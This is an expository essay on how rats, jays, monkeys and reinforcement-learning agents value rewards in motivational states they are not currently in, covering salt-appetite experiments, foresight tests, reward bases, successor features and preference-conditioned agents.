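The rats approached the salt lever the first time it appeared, and within a few seconds they were grasping, sniffing and nibbling it. They pressed it over 1,000 per cent more than on any earlier day. Their behaviour towards the sugar lever did not change, and they still ignored the third lever, so the drugs had not simply made them more excitable or more interested in levers. Most of them licked their lips or paws at the salt lever, as rats do when something tastes good.

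None of the rats had yet tasted strong salt in the new state. When Robinson and Berridge gave it to them later that day, the rats showed 40 times as many signs of pleasure as on any earlier day, but pairing the lever with salt they now enjoyed did not make the lever more attractive than it already was. Once their salt levels were back to normal, the rats partly returned to avoiding the lever, again before tasting the 9 per cent solution in that state.

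A learner that stores only cached values can't do this, because its value for the salt lever would stay negative until something pleasant followed the lever. A planner that retrieves the value of outcomes from memory can't do it either, because it has only a negative value stored for strong salt. Dayan and Berridge identify this gap in planning for wholly new states, which the rats somehow overcame.

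### Where the worth of salt came from

Dayan and Berridge argue that the lever must have made the rats expect saltiness in particular, and that this expectation was separate from the memory that saltiness was unpleasant. If the lever had signaled only "something bad", a shortage of salt could not have changed how the rats valued it. Circuits that respond to the state of the body could then give the expected taste a new worth. They call this a model-based form of Pavlovian learning. "Pavlovian" means that the animal reacts to a signal whether or not its reaction achieves anything, as when the rats nibbled a lever that did nothing.

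Dayan and Berridge suggest that the model might be simple, little more than Pavlov's idea that a signal triggers some of the same sensory activity as the thing it signals. They also report that the salt signal and the shortage acted together in the brain. In a separate group of rats, parts of the reward system became much more active when the lever appeared during the shortage than during the shortage alone.

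The change is harder to express as an equation. An earlier model from Berridge's group multiplies the learned worth of a signal, r, by a factor κ that stands for bodily need. This works for things that are already pleasant, since hunger makes a liked food more attractive. But if r is −2, a larger κ makes the product more negative. For unpleasant things, the model instead adds the logarithm of κ to r. With κ at 20, −2 becomes about +1, and the rat approaches. This gives the right result, but nobody had a good reason for using different rules for pleasant and unpleasant things.

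Smith and Read (2018) use multiplication alone in *A multiple attribute model resolves a conflict between additive and multiplicative models*. They propose that the rat imagines tasting the solution again and judges its features separately. Strong salt water supplies a lot of salt, scored 1, but also risks leaving the body with too much, scored −1. Milder salt water supplies half as much salt without that risk. The rat multiplies each score by how much that feature currently matters to it and adds the results. If the risk always has a weight of 2, the totals are as follows.

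| Weight on getting salt | Mild salt water | Strong salt water |
|---|---|---|
| −1 (too much salt already) | −0.5 | −3 |
| 1 (short of salt) | 0.5 | −1 |
| 3 (very short of salt) | 1.5 | 1 |

As the need for salt grows, strong salt water goes from repulsive to attractive, while mild salt water stays the better of the two throughout. Both results fit the recordings that the earlier model was built to explain. However, as with the reward bases, the need must have a stored value to act on, so the rat in Smith and Read's model has to give saltiness a positive score before it has ever enjoyed salt. The equation describes how that score combines with the rat's need, but not where the score comes from.

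Byrnes thinks it is inborn. In his account, a large part of the brain learns to predict how well things are going in general, and this prediction is usually what makes a plan attractive. Many smaller parts learn to predict particular bodily events, such as tasting salt or feeling sick. Evolution has wired the hypothalamus and brainstem to respond to these specific predictions according to the body's condition.

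The two experiments would then involve different ways of revaluing, both described earlier. Dickinson and Dawson's rats had tasted sugar water while thirsty, and so had learned a rule linking the feeling of thirst to the worth of sugar water. The salt rats had learned no such rule. On this view, they expected salt just as strongly before the injection as after it, but after the injection the inborn circuits in their brainstems gave that expectation a positive value.

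Byrnes thinks a thirsty rat that ignores the sugar lever may have all the necessary information in its brain. The inborn circuits reward drinking when the body lacks water, and the learned part has stored that the lever brings something to drink. But when the rat is only thinking about the lever, the expectation of a drink doesn't reach the inborn circuits, so the brain doesn't combine the two pieces of information.

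A third explanation is that the rats learned the value of salt while growing up, and were not born knowing it. They may have been very slightly short of salt now and then, and some of their feed must have tasted faintly salty. If so, they could have learned that salty things are better when they are short of salt, and applied this to a much stronger taste and a much greater need. Byrnes raises this possibility but doesn't favour it.

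### Near and distant outcomes

These explanations have to account for both the sugar-water rats and the salt rats, and the two experiments differ in several ways. The first involved thirst rather than a need for salt. Its rats also had to act to get the sugar water, whereas the salt arrived whatever the rats did. The timing differed too, because the salt was squirted the instant the lever withdrew, after eight seconds, while a rat that pressed for sugar water still had to walk to the dispenser, push open a flap and drink.

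The kind of test probably matters more than the need. Robinson and Berridge point out that in other experiments, rats newly short of salt began to favour actions that had earned them salt only after tasting it in that state. So rats can fail the salt test too, when it requires them to choose an action rather than react to a signal.

That seems to favour Dayan and Berridge's division between Pavlovian reactions and purposeful actions, but an observation by Balleine complicates it. His rats had to press a lever and then push open a flap to reach the food. Both are purposeful actions, yet in the same session each group of rats revalued opening the flap but not pressing the lever. Rats trained hungry and tested full, with no experience of the food when full, kept pressing the lever but rarely opened the flap. Rats trained full and tested hungry pressed slowly but often opened the flap.

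The flap may have smelled of food, which would have made it a signal too. But when Balleine and his colleagues examined this more carefully in 1995, they again found that tasting the food in the new state mattered less for actions close to eating and more for actions further from it. Dayan and Berridge describe a similar gradient among signals. A signal that comes directly before food loses its appeal as soon as the food does, while one that only comes before another signal is less affected. Distance from the outcome therefore seems to explain more than whether the behaviour is Pavlovian or purposeful.

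Dickinson discovered the same thing on holiday in Sicily. He ate watermelon one afternoon, drank too much wine and was sick that night. The next morning he was thirsty and went looking for more watermelon. He felt queasy only when he got near the stalls and saw the fruit, and he gagged when he put some in his mouth. Byrnes takes this to mean that Dickinson's brain predicted nausea only when watermelon was close by, whereas his learned sense that watermelon is good could motivate him from across town. Byrnes has since added that, in people at least, some bodily predictions don't require the object to be nearby, since the mere thought of watermelon would presumably have turned Dickinson's stomach after that morning.

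Robinson and Berridge cite a report that elephants in Kenya follow the smell of volcanic smoke back to a mountain where they once found salt. A bodily need seems to draw them from far away, but an adult elephant has probably eaten salt before while short of it, an experience the rats lacked.

A lever experiment with salt looks at first like a counterexample. In 1968 Krieckhaus and Wolf found that rats made short of salt pressed more on a lever that had previously earned them salt water, even though they had never tasted salt while short of it. In 1983 Dickinson and Nicholas investigated why. Some of their rats pressed a lever for salt water and were occasionally given plain water without pressing. The others pressed for plain water and were occasionally given salt water, and both groups received salt water equally often. Dickinson and Nicholas then disconnected the lever and made the rats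 short of salt.

The two groups pressed equally often, whether or not pressing had brought them salt water. Rats pressed more when they were short of salt, and more if they had often tasted salt water during training. If they had worked out that the lever would bring something they now needed, those whose lever had brought salt water should have pressed more than those whose lever had brought only plain water. Byrnes suggests that the chamber itself had become a signal for salt. On this account, being in the chamber while short of salt made the rats generally eager to do something, and pressing the lever was the obvious thing to do.

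This result is also some evidence against the idea that the rats had learned about salt from mild shortages earlier in life. When rats learn from experience what a drink is worth in some state, they use that knowledge to choose between a lever and a chain. If Dickinson and Nicholas's rats had learned in the same way that salt is good when one needs it, those whose lever had led to salt should have pressed more. They didn't, which suggests that whatever they knew about salt was not learned in this way. The result isn't conclusive, because what rats learn from faintly salty feed might be too weak to affect how much they press a lever but strong enough to affect how they respond to a signal that comes seconds before the taste.

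Rats sometimes apply what they have learned about one drink to another. Shipley and Colwill repeated the sugar-water experiment in 1996, and their rats favoured the right action when thirsty without any preparatory tasting. They had used a weaker sugar solution, and Dickinson and Balleine got the same result when they weakened theirs. Their explanation is that very dilute sugar water tastes much like water, which the rats had drunk when thirsty all their lives. An experimenter testing whether an animal can value something in a new state therefore has to consider what the animal would treat as the same thing.

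Dayan and Berridge offer another reason why an animal might fail to revalue an outcome. With long training, its expectation may lose detail, until the animal associates the lever with "something tasty" rather than with sugar water. This could explain why animals sometimes keep working for a food that has since made them ill. But it can't fully explain the behavior of the thirsty rats. Those that tasted the sugar solution after training then chose the action that had earned it, so they must still have remembered which action that was.

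### Acting before the need arrives

In both experiments the rats already had the relevant need during testing. They were thirsty when they chose between the lever and the chain, and short of salt when the salt lever appeared. At most, they revalued things once they had the need, so neither study shows foresight. Robinson and Berridge's rats could not have foreseen their need for salt, since they had no reason to expect the injection that caused it.

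Many psychologists have doubted that animals other than humans can act for the sake of a need they do not currently feel. The claim that they can't is called the Bischof-Köhler hypothesis. A squirrel that buries nuts in autumn is consistent with the hypothesis if it does so by instinct or because something in its present condition prompts it. Suddendorf and Corballis (2007) made the sceptics' case in *The evolution of foresight*, a long article on whether "mental time travel" is unique to humans.

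The review *Neuroscientist's Behavioral Toolbox for Studying Episodic-Like Memory* uses an Estonian story to illustrate what a good test requires. A girl dreams of a party where she can't eat a delicious pudding because she has no spoon, so the next night she goes to bed with a spoon under her pillow. An animal passes the "spoon test" if it prepares for a specific need in another place without any prompt from its present surroundings. The review reports that the hardest part is making sure the animal doesn't already want the reward.

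The agent with two levers shows another difficulty. Suppose that on every run it is hungry when it presses a lever and thirsty by the time the bread or water arrives. It learns from the rewards it gets, so its cached values settle at 1.62 for the bread lever and 9 for the water lever. From then on it presses the water lever while it is hungry and not yet thirsty, and its estimates are correct for the preference it will have when the water comes. But it does not predict that it will be thirsty, so if it stayed hungry one day, it would still press the water lever.

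Trial and error can therefore produce behaviour that looks like foresight, as long as the need reliably arises before the reward arrives. To show that an animal has worked out what it will want, an experimenter has to rule out both trial-and-error learning and present desire as explanations.

### What the jays stored

Scrub-jays hide food and retrieve it later, which makes them good subjects for such experiments. A jay that has eaten a lot of one food temporarily loses interest in it but still wants other foods. In 2007, Correia, Dickinson and Clayton used this to separate what the birds wanted when hiding food from what they would want when retrieving it. For example, a jay might be full of peanuts when it hides food and full of something else when it returns. If it can look ahead, it should hide peanuts even though it doesn't want to eat them at the time. The researchers reported that the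 jays came to store the food they would want later.

According to *Indicators and Criteria of Consciousness in Animals and Intelligent Machines*, Suddendorf and Corballis dispute the result, arguing that the birds did not prefer to store the food that would become more desirable. Amodio, Brea and colleagues (2021), in *Testing two competing hypotheses for Eurasian jays’ caching for the future*, question its explanation, pointing out that the birds hid food in three separate sessions. A jay that dug up peanuts when it wanted them may have remembered hiding them and become more inclined to hide peanuts next time. It would then have learned from a good outcome, much as the agent with two levers does, but it would have needed a far better memory to connect the outcome with something it did long before. Scrub-jays do learn from what they find on their return, since in another study they stopped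 hiding a food that was always spoiled when they came back for it.

An experiment by Raby and her colleagues gave the birds no chance to learn in this way. On six mornings, each jay woke in one of two rooms. One room always had breakfast, and in the other the bird got no food for the first two hours. The food was powdered so the birds couldn't hide any. Then, one evening, they unexpectedly got whole nuts and access to both rooms. The eight birds hid an average of 16.3 items in the room without breakfast and 5.4 in the other, according to *Time in mind*, a 2026 review of research on time and memory. The review adds that the birds were not hungry at the time and treats the result as evidence of foresight.

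The birds had never hidden food in those rooms before, so they could not have been repeating something that had worked there. But they might have an inborn tendency to spread their stores around and to put food where they have not seen any. This would help a bird whose stores might be stolen, and it would not require thinking about tomorrow. Amodio and colleagues observe that this tendency and learning at retrieval can together explain all the jay experiments, though neither can alone.

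Amodio and his colleagues argue that foresight has to be tested against each of these explanations. They began with the tendency to spread stores around, using a test in which a planner would do the opposite of a bird that merely evens out its stores. Nine Eurasian jays began the study, and six reached the test. Over nine days each bird visited three rooms in rotation, while its food alternated between peanuts and macadamia nuts. By the ninth day, a bird that started in room A with peanuts had found peanuts there twice and macadamias once, so a bird that evens out its stores should put macadamias in room A. But if the pattern continued, the bird would be in room A with macadamias on the tenth day, so a planner should put peanuts there.

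The birds did neither. The best explanation of the results, with a probability of 99.7 per cent among the models compared, was that each bird had favourite foods and didn't care which room it put them in. A jay called Caracas hid 8, 11 and 9 peanuts in the three rooms and no macadamias. One bird hid nothing, and another hid a single nut. A simpler version of the experiment, in which each room had either food or no food, also supported neither hypothesis.

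This is weak evidence that jays can't plan, because it comes from so few birds and so little hidden food. In the first experiment, the jays also had to keep track of a three-day and a two-day cycle at once, which Amodio and his colleagues acknowledge is a lot to ask. The test was about where food would be, not whether the bird would want it, so a jay could fail it and still know what it will want to eat tomorrow.

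### Dates and thirst

Naqshbandi and Roberts (2006), in *Anticipation of future events in squirrel monkeys (Saimiri sciureus) and rats*, tested the hypothesis with thirst. They took away the water bottle of an animal that was not thirsty and offered the animal a choice between a small and a large amount of food. Eating made the animal thirsty, and it got its water back sooner if it had taken the small amount. According to the New York Times, a monkey that took one piece of date got its water back after half an hour, while a monkey that took four waited three hours.

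The monkeys normally took four pieces, but under these conditions they learned to take one. When the experimenters stopped withholding water, they went back to four. The rats took the larger amount throughout. The monkeys were not thirsty when they chose, so present thirst can't explain their choice. But they learned it over repeated trials, during which a cached value for "take one piece" would also have risen, because the water arrived when they were thirsty enough to enjoy it. Their return to four pieces fits this explanation too.

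Paxton and Hampton (2009), in *Tests of planning and the Bischof-Köhler hypothesis in rhesus monkeys (Macaca mulatta)*, note that the earlier study used only two monkeys. They tried the same procedure with rhesus monkeys, which did not change their choices. They then varied the design in four further experiments to find out why. Monkeys that were not thirsty did act to relieve their future thirst, but only when the consequences followed soon after the choice.

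Paxton and Hampton conclude that the monkeys had trouble connecting an action with a much later result, not that they couldn't anticipate a need they didn't feel. If so, failing this kind of test does little to support the Bischof-Köhler hypothesis. Passing it at short delays is also weak evidence against the hypothesis, because animals could pass through ordinary learning, which works well when the result comes quickly.

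The rats may have failed for the same reason. *What Behavioral Abilities Emerged at Key Milestones in Human Brain Evolution?*, a 2021 review, found only this one study of the hypothesis in non-primate mammals, so there is little other evidence to settle the question for rats.

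## How can a learning system compute values for a reward it is not receiving?

The hungry agent learned values of 8.1 for the left lever and 2.7 for the right, and neither was useful once it became thirsty. Each value combines the lever's outcome with how much that outcome was worth at the time. An agent that represents these separately can combine the same outcome with its worth in a different motivational state, including one the agent is not in. Engineers can build such an agent in several ways, which differ mainly in what someone has to supply beforehand.

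### Making thirst an input

The smallest change to the original agent is to let its estimate depend on its state as well as its situation. In place of V(x), where x is the situation, it learns V(x,s) from

error = r + γV(x′,s′) − V(x,s)

where x′ and s′ are the situation and state one step later. The agent would then keep four numbers for the two levers, and with enough practice in both states it would get all four right.

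*Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning* (Yoshida, Sprekeler and Gutkin, 2025) describes agents of this kind whose reward depends on their own bodies. Such an agent has internal levels, such as food and water, and an ideal value for each. The reward for an outcome is how much closer it brings the levels to the ideal. Suppose an agent is short of food by 3 units and of water by 4, so its straight-line distance from the ideal is 5. A drink that supplies 3 units of water reduces that distance to √(3² + 1²), or about 3.16, so the reward is 1.84. If the agent first eats enough to end its hunger, the distance is 4, and the same drink reduces it to 1, for a reward of 3. Hunger therefore makes the same drink less rewarding, even when the agent is equally thirsty.

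Because the next state appears in the error, this agent can also learn to act before a need arises. Yoshida et al. discuss a simulation in which a bell signals that an animal is about to get cold. At first the animal shivers only once it is cold, but after many rounds it shivers when the bell rings and keeps its temperature near the ideal.

This agent learns about a need only by having it. Millidge and colleagues object that it starts with no information about how thirst affects the value of water, so it learns slowly and may have to learn almost from scratch for every degree of thirst. In a wholly new state, it has no experience on which to base its estimates. A neural network would still produce a number for the right lever under extreme thirst, but if it had never trained on thirst, its training would not have made that number correct.

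### One value for each kind of reward

Millidge and his co-authors build in more from the start. They assume that every reward is a weighted sum of a few kinds of reward, which they call reward bases:

r(x) = w₁r₁(x) + w₂r₂(x) + …

Here r₁ might be the amount of bread and r₂ the amount of water, and the weights are how much the agent needs each. The agent learns a separate value for each kind, by the usual method but with the weights left out:

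errorᵢ = rᵢ(x) + γVᵢ(x′) − Vᵢ(x)

It applies the weights only when it needs a total:

V(x) = w₁V₁(x) + w₂V₂(x) + …

For the two levers, with weights of 10 for bread and 3 for water when hungry, and 2 and 10 when thirsty, this gives

| | Bread stored | Water stored | Value when hungry | Value when thirsty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left lever | 0.81 | 0 | 8.1 | 1.62 |
| Right lever | 0 | 0.9 | 2.7 | 9 |

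After training in a single state, the agent has every value in the table. When it becomes thirsty, it changes two weights and presses the right lever on its first try. It can also use the thirsty weights while it is still hungry, so it can compute in the morning that the right lever will be worth 9 in the afternoon.

The agent has to apply the weights after learning rather than before. Millidge and colleagues compare their model with an earlier one that also keeps a value for each kind of reward but multiplies the reward by the need before storing it. The two models behave identically while needs stay constant. When needs change, the earlier model's stored values still reflect the old needs, and the agent must taste bread again to correct those values.

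The total is right only if the weights stay the same while the rewards keep coming. Suppose a lever delivers a loaf at once and another at every later step. With a discount of 0.9, the agent stores 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10 loaves and values the lever at 100 when hungry. But it will be full after a loaf or two, and the rest will be worth little. An agent that takes its state as an input can learn this, because eating changes s′.

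There is also some evidence that animals learn less about rewards they don't currently need. Millidge and colleagues cite a study in which fish preferred a stimulus they had first encountered when hungry to an equally palatable one they had first encountered when full, and the preference outlasted the hunger. To fit such results, they propose a version of the model in which need also scales the prediction error. Each update then scales with the square of the need, so an agent with a fifth of the usual hunger learns about bread at a twenty-fifth of the usual speed. An agent that was full when it explored would have almost no stored value for bread to reweight later.

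### Nineteen neurons from one monkey

On the standard account, dopamine neurons signal a single prediction error for all kinds of reward. If the brain uses reward bases, some of these neurons should respond more to errors about food and others to errors about drink. Millidge and colleagues tested this on recordings by Lak and co-workers, the only suitable published data they knew of. A monkey saw one of five pictures, each followed 1.5 seconds later by a certain amount of juice or banana. Its earlier choices between the pictures had shown how much it valued each reward.

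The monkey's two favourite rewards were the largest juice and the largest banana. On the standard account, neurons that respond strongly to the picture for one should respond strongly to the picture for the other. Across 19 neurons, the correlation was slightly negative and close to zero. One neuron that tracked the volume of juice fired less than usual when the monkey saw the picture for the largest banana, its second-favourite reward. In 7 of the 19 neurons, the response to value differed significantly between juice and banana. This count was not corrected for multiple tests, but chance alone would produce about one such neuron, and none of 1,000 shuffles of the juice and banana labels produced as many as seven.

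All the neurons also responded to value in general, and most seemed to carry a mixture of the two errors. Millidge and his co-authors show in a simulation that a network can learn the right values from such mixtures. They call their test on the neurons preliminary because all 19 came from one animal. The test also supports only half of the model, because the monkey wanted both food and drink throughout. The recordings suggest that the brain learns about the two separately, but they can't show that it reweights what it has learned when the animal's needs change.

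### Counting what follows

Reward bases require someone to decide in advance which kinds of reward matter. An older idea, the successor representation, postpones that decision. For each situation, the agent learns how often it can expect to visit each situation afterwards, giving less weight to later visits. To get a value, it multiplies these expected visits by the reward in each situation and adds the results. This works for any reward but needs far more storage. In a room of 36 squares with three kinds of object, Millidge and colleagues' reward-basis agent stored 108 numbers, while the successor representation stored 1,296. The two performed about equally well.

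Barreto, Dabney and colleagues (2016), in *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, proposed something in between. The designer picks features φ, which can be any measurable aspects of what happens, and assumes that reward is φ·w, each feature times its weight, added up. For each action a, the agent learns the successor features ψ(x,a), the discounted total of each feature that it can expect after taking a. The value of the action is then

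Q(x,a) = ψ(x,a)·w

Barreto and his colleagues give the example of an animal whose desire for water and food changes with thirst and hunger. If the features are amounts of bread and water, the arithmetic is the same as for reward bases. But features need not be rewards, and could include the colour of the bread, which would matter if the agent later came to care about it.

### When the old habits are the wrong ones

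A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and the stored totals rest on the assumption that the agent will keep following the policy it had when it learned them. This causes no trouble with only two levers, because the agent has nothing left to decide after pressing one. But suppose a third lever opens a cupboard one step later. The agent can then take two loaves or two bottles of water, which arrive one step after the cupboard opens. While hungry, it always takes the loaves, so for this lever it stores 0.81 × 2 = 1.62 of bread and no water.

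When the agent becomes thirsty, it values the third lever at 1.62 × 2 = 3.24 and the right lever at 9, so it presses right. Opening the cupboard and taking the water would have been worth 16.2. The agent had the correct weights and a stored value for each kind of reward, but it chose wrong because it estimated the values as if it would still act like a hungry agent on reaching the cupboard.

Barreto and colleagues address this with generalised policy improvement. The agent keeps successor features for several policies, such as one it learned when hungry and one it learned when thirsty. To choose, it values each action under each stored policy, using its present weights, and takes the action with the highest value anywhere:

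choose the a that maximises maxᵢ ψᵢ(x,a)·w

The thirsty policy takes water from the cupboard, so its stored estimate for the third lever is 1.62 of water, and the agent now correctly values that lever at 16.2. The method also helps when the agent's hunger and thirst fall between the levels it trained at. If the agent is mildly thirsty, with weights of 4 for bread and 8 for water, the right lever is worth 7.2. The third lever is worth 6.48 under the hungry policy and 12.96 under the thirsty one, so the agent opens the cupboard.

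Barreto and his co-authors prove that if the stored values are exact, the resulting behaviour is at least as good, in every situation, as any of the stored policies, though it may still fall short of the best possible. If the cupboard contains a pot of soup that counts as 1.2 loaves and 1.2 bottles, a hungry agent prefers two loaves, by 20 to 15.6, and a thirsty one prefers two bottles, by 20 to 14.4, so neither stored policy ever takes the soup. An agent that is both hungry and thirsty, with weights of 6 and 6, would get 12 from the loaves or the bottles and 14.4 from the soup. Once at the cupboard, it would choose the soup, provided it had ever tried it. But when it is deciding which lever to press, it values the cupboard at 0.81 × 12 = 9.72 instead of the true 11.66, because both stored policies would leave the soup there. It would therefore choose another lever worth 10.5 over the cupboard.

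They also prove a limit on how much the agent can lose in this way:

loss ≤ 2/(1 − γ) × (φ_max × distance to the nearest trained weights + ε)

Here φ_max is the largest size the features can have, and ε is the largest error in the stored values. When the agent is both hungry and thirsty, its weights are 5 units from the hungry weights. With φ_max at 2, γ at 0.9 and exact stored values, the loss is at most 200. Nothing in the cupboard is worth more than 14.4 to this agent, so that limit is too loose to be useful. The formula is more useful as a guide to training, because it shows that the guarantee improves as the trained preferences get closer to the ones the agent will need. *Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Features and Generalised Policy Improvement* (2018) extends the guarantees to rewards that are not an exact weighted sum of the features.

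In practice the method did much better than that limit might suggest. Barreto and colleagues had an agent collect three types of objects in four rooms, and they changed the reward for each type 250 times. Their method earned more than twice the average return of a rival method that also reused old policies. In a second test, a simulated robot arm trained to reach 4 targets also got better at reaching 8 others. However, the features were the distances to all 12 targets, so the designers had already told the agent what it would need to track.

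### Agents that take a preference as an input

A library of policies grows with every preference it has to cover. The alternative is to train one network that takes the weights as an input. *On Preference Coverage Collapse from Hindsight Relabeling in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the usual definition,

Q(x,a,w) = the expected value of w·G

where G lists the discounted total of each kind of reward. In training, the agent gets different weights at different times and has to earn as much as it can by each. It is moved by many preferences in turn, and afterwards it can give values for one that is not moving it now.

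Successor features can also take weights as an input, so that weights determine the behaviour being predicted as well as its value. *A Unified Framework for Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (Di Ventura, Kleuker and colleagues, 2025) describes these "universal" successor features, ψ(x,a,w), which estimate what will follow if the agent behaves optimally for weights w. Multiplying them by the same w gives the value of that behaviour to an agent with those preferences. Multiplying them by different weights can give the value to a thirsty agent of acting like a hungry one. For the third lever, that value is 3.24, which the agent can compare with the 16.2 it would get by behaving as a thirsty agent should.

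A network can accept any preference weights as input without having learned from all of them. One common way to reduce the amount of training data needed is to relabel an attempt afterwards, as though the agent had been asked for whatever mix of rewards it got. *On Preference Coverage Collapse* shows how this can go wrong with a simulated hopping robot that falls over within a few dozen steps. Relabeling replaces every preference the robot was given during the attempt with the one narrow mix it achieved before falling, so it trains on a much smaller range of preferences than its designers intended.

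A good average score also does not show that the network is using the preference weights. *Controllability in preference-conditioned multi-objective reinforcement learning* (2026) includes, for comparison, an agent that is trained on the same varied preferences but never receives them as input. It learns a compromise that does well on average across them. A household assistant trained this way might satisfy most users fairly well and still bring a very thirsty person the same bread and water it brings everyone else.

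Goal-conditioned agents, a related family, take a goal as input, usually a place to reach. Such a goal can't express a preference to avoid something. Sobal, Zhang and colleagues (2025) therefore left purely goal-conditioned agents out when they tested agents on escaping a pursuer in *Learning from Reward-Free Offline Data*.

### Planning with two models

Besides its model of the world, a planner needs a model of reward, which gives u(c,s). If the model of the world also predicts the agent's state s at each future step, the planner can search for the sequence of actions with the highest predicted

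u(c₀,s₀) + γu(c₁,s₁) + γ²u(c₂,s₂) + …

Because the state can differ from step to step, the planner values the endless supply of bread correctly if it can predict that it will get full. It can just as easily judge the whole sequence by its present state or by a later one. Which it should use is a separate question. Yoshida and colleagues point out that the two models need not be equally good. An agent might predict well how its own needs will change, just as people can predict when they will be hungry, but know very little about where the food is.

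Sobal and his co-authors compared planning with five methods that learn behaviour directly, training all of them on recordings of movement that contained no rewards. To make the planner flee a pursuer, they only had to reverse the sign of its objective, so that it maximised its distance from the pursuer instead of minimising it. It escaped more successfully than HILP, a method that learns to move in any chosen direction across a learned map and so can also be directed away from a target. The planner was the only method that coped with unfamiliar mazes after training on as few as five layouts.

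However, with plentiful, good recordings of one fixed pair of rooms, HILP reached its goal every time, while the planner did so only 79.6 per cent of the time. When none of the recordings passed through the door between the rooms, HILP still succeeded every time and the planner's success rate fell to 34.4 per cent. The planner also took about 100 times as long to run. These were simple navigation tasks, and Sobal and colleagues say it is unclear whether the results would apply to physical robots.

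### Does an animal have to plan to do this?

The rats that rushed to the salt lever are the main evidence in a dispute about how the brain computes values. Dayan and Berridge treat the rats' behaviour as a simple form of model-based learning. Millidge and colleagues argue that it needs no model of what leads to what. In their account, a rat stores how much salt to expect in total after the lever appears, and weights that amount negatively when its body has too much salt and positively when it has too little. The rat needn't represent that a squirt of salt water comes next.

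The argument for a simple mechanism is partly anatomical. Researchers usually attribute planning and successor representations to the cortex, but fruit flies, which have no cortex, also adjust their behaviour to their needs. Flies have separate dopamine neurons for rewards such as sugar and water. This makes a simple mechanism plausible, although a rat could have one and also plan.

*A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience* treats incentive salience, the state-dependent "wanting" that a cue triggers, as separate from both cached values and planning. One reason to separate them is that a person with an addiction can want a drug intensely while correctly predicting that it won't be worth it. A planner that acted on its own predictions would not want the drug in that case.

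Dopamine recordings from rats show that the revaluation is fast, but they don't show how it happens. Robke, Arbab and colleagues (2024), in *Value-Driven Adaptations of Mesolimbic Dopamine Release*, found that a cue for food released less dopamine once rats were full, without the rats having to experience the cue and the unwanted food together again. It made no difference whether the rats were sated with that food in particular or more generally. The researchers conclude that both model-based and model-free mechanisms are at work. Millidge and colleagues use reward bases to reproduce a similar result from another laboratory, where rats were full of either food or sucrose and the dopamine response to the lever for that reward fell on the first trial. But they chose the weights to fit the data, so although the match shows that reward bases can produce this pattern, it does little to rule out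 planning.

A better test would change which lever delivers the food, rather than what the rat needs. If a rat learned separately that the left lever's bread now came from the right lever, a planner could use this at once, while an agent with reward bases would have to press the levers again to update its values. Millidge and his co-authors would also have trouble explaining why thirsty rats ignored the sugar-water lever until they had tasted sugar water while thirsty. If those rats had a stored value for water, raising its weight should have sent them straight to the lever. Reward bases may describe how rats react to a signal better than how they choose an action.

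### Where the weights come from

All these designs replace the problem of computing values with the problem of setting the weights, or in a planner, u(c,s). For a few bodily needs, evolution or an engineer can supply a rule for doing this. Millidge and colleagues suggest making each weight proportional to the gap between the ideal level of something and its present level. A rat with such a rule for salt would value salt the first time it ran short, but it would need to have the rule, and to have been tracking salt separately, before the shortage. Millidge and colleagues assume that the rat is born tracking salt and learns during training how much to expect after each lever. There is no obvious rule of this kind for how much someone will care about quiet after having a child.

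If the weights are a forecast, any error in the forecast carries over into the values. Suppose the hungry agent predicts the weights it will have when thirsty with the same projection bias as the packer, with an alpha of 0.4. It will use 5.2 for bread and 7.2 for water instead of the true 2 and 10. It then values the left lever at 4.21 and the right at 6.48, when they will be worth 1.62 and 9. More practice with the levers would not correct the mistake, because the agent has already learned what they do.

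The other common method is to infer the weights from examples. Given a list of outcomes and their rewards, the agent picks the weights w that minimize the sum of (r − φ·w)². Bagot (2026), in *Exploration and Online Transfer with Behavioral Foundation Models*, points out that such a list often doesn't exist. If the reward is a user's reaction, the agent has to act before it can find out what that reaction is. Bagot proposes using the trained agent to decide what to try, and treats the choice between trying something new and using what it has learned as a version of the gambler's problem of which slot machine to play.

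Even with a list, the best overall fit may be a poor guide to what matters most. Suppose an agent that tracks only bread and water sees ten bottles. Nine hold plain water, worth 3 each to a hungry user, and the tenth also contains a medicine that makes it worth 93. All ten look the same to the agent, so the best single weight for water is their average value, 12. The agent therefore ranks plain water above bread, which is worth 10, and still can't tell which bottle has the medicine. *Task Inference Beyond Least Squares in Behavioral Foundation Models* (2026) warns of a similar problem in real systems, where minimising the average error can leave the highest rewards badly reconstructed and lead the agent to choose behaviour that isn't the best for the task.

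### Rewards nobody prepared for

If a lever dispensed the medicine as a dry pill, the agent would record no bread and no water for that lever, so the lever's value would be zero under any weights, however ill the user became. A designer can add medicine to the list of features, but the list will always be missing something else.

Forward-backward representations are a leading method for learning features instead of choosing them by hand. They learn two lists of numbers whose product approximates how likely each action is to lead to each later event. In principle, they can then find the best behaviour for any reward. *Can We Really Learn One Representation to Optimize All Rewards?* (Zheng, Jayanth and Eysenbach, 2026) proves that they can do so exactly only if the lists are at least as long as the number of possible pairs of situation and action, which is infinite when positions and movements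 are continuous. With shorter lists, the predicted values for some rewards are always wrong by an arbitrarily large amount. This is because, much as with the pill, a reward may depend on something the lists leave out.

Zheng and colleagues also found that, even in a world with three situations, the method had not settled on the right answer after 100,000 rounds of training. They propose a simpler version that learns what follows from the behaviour in its training data and then improves on that behaviour once for each new reward. It scored 24 per cent higher on average over ten sets of simulated tasks. The score rose from 246 to 645 on tasks with a four-legged robot but fell from 400 to 379 on tasks with a walking robot, where a rival method scored 619. Because the simpler version improves on the old behaviour only once, it can miss rewards that would take several rounds of improvement to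 reach, as the hungry agent missed the water in the cupboard.

Errors are smaller when new rewards resemble those the designers had in mind. *Robust Successor Features* (2026) trained agents in four versions of a simple world and tested them on a grid of 620 new combinations of the reward for each step and the probabilities of where it leads. The average error in the predicted values was 0.063, compared with 0.131 for universal successor features with the same training and 0.186 for a version that allowed only for changing rewards. But the researchers gave the agents the true reward weights at test time, so these figures exclude any error in working out what is wanted.

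Di Ventura and colleagues distinguish errors that come from picking the wrong behaviour, describing the reward badly, and learning the stored quantities imperfectly. They measured all three in a small world of four rooms with 104 positions. The methods they compared had different weaknesses but similar total errors. The comparison left out planners because Di Ventura and colleagues reserve the term "zero-shot" for agents that choose among behaviours they have already learned, and a planner creates new ones.

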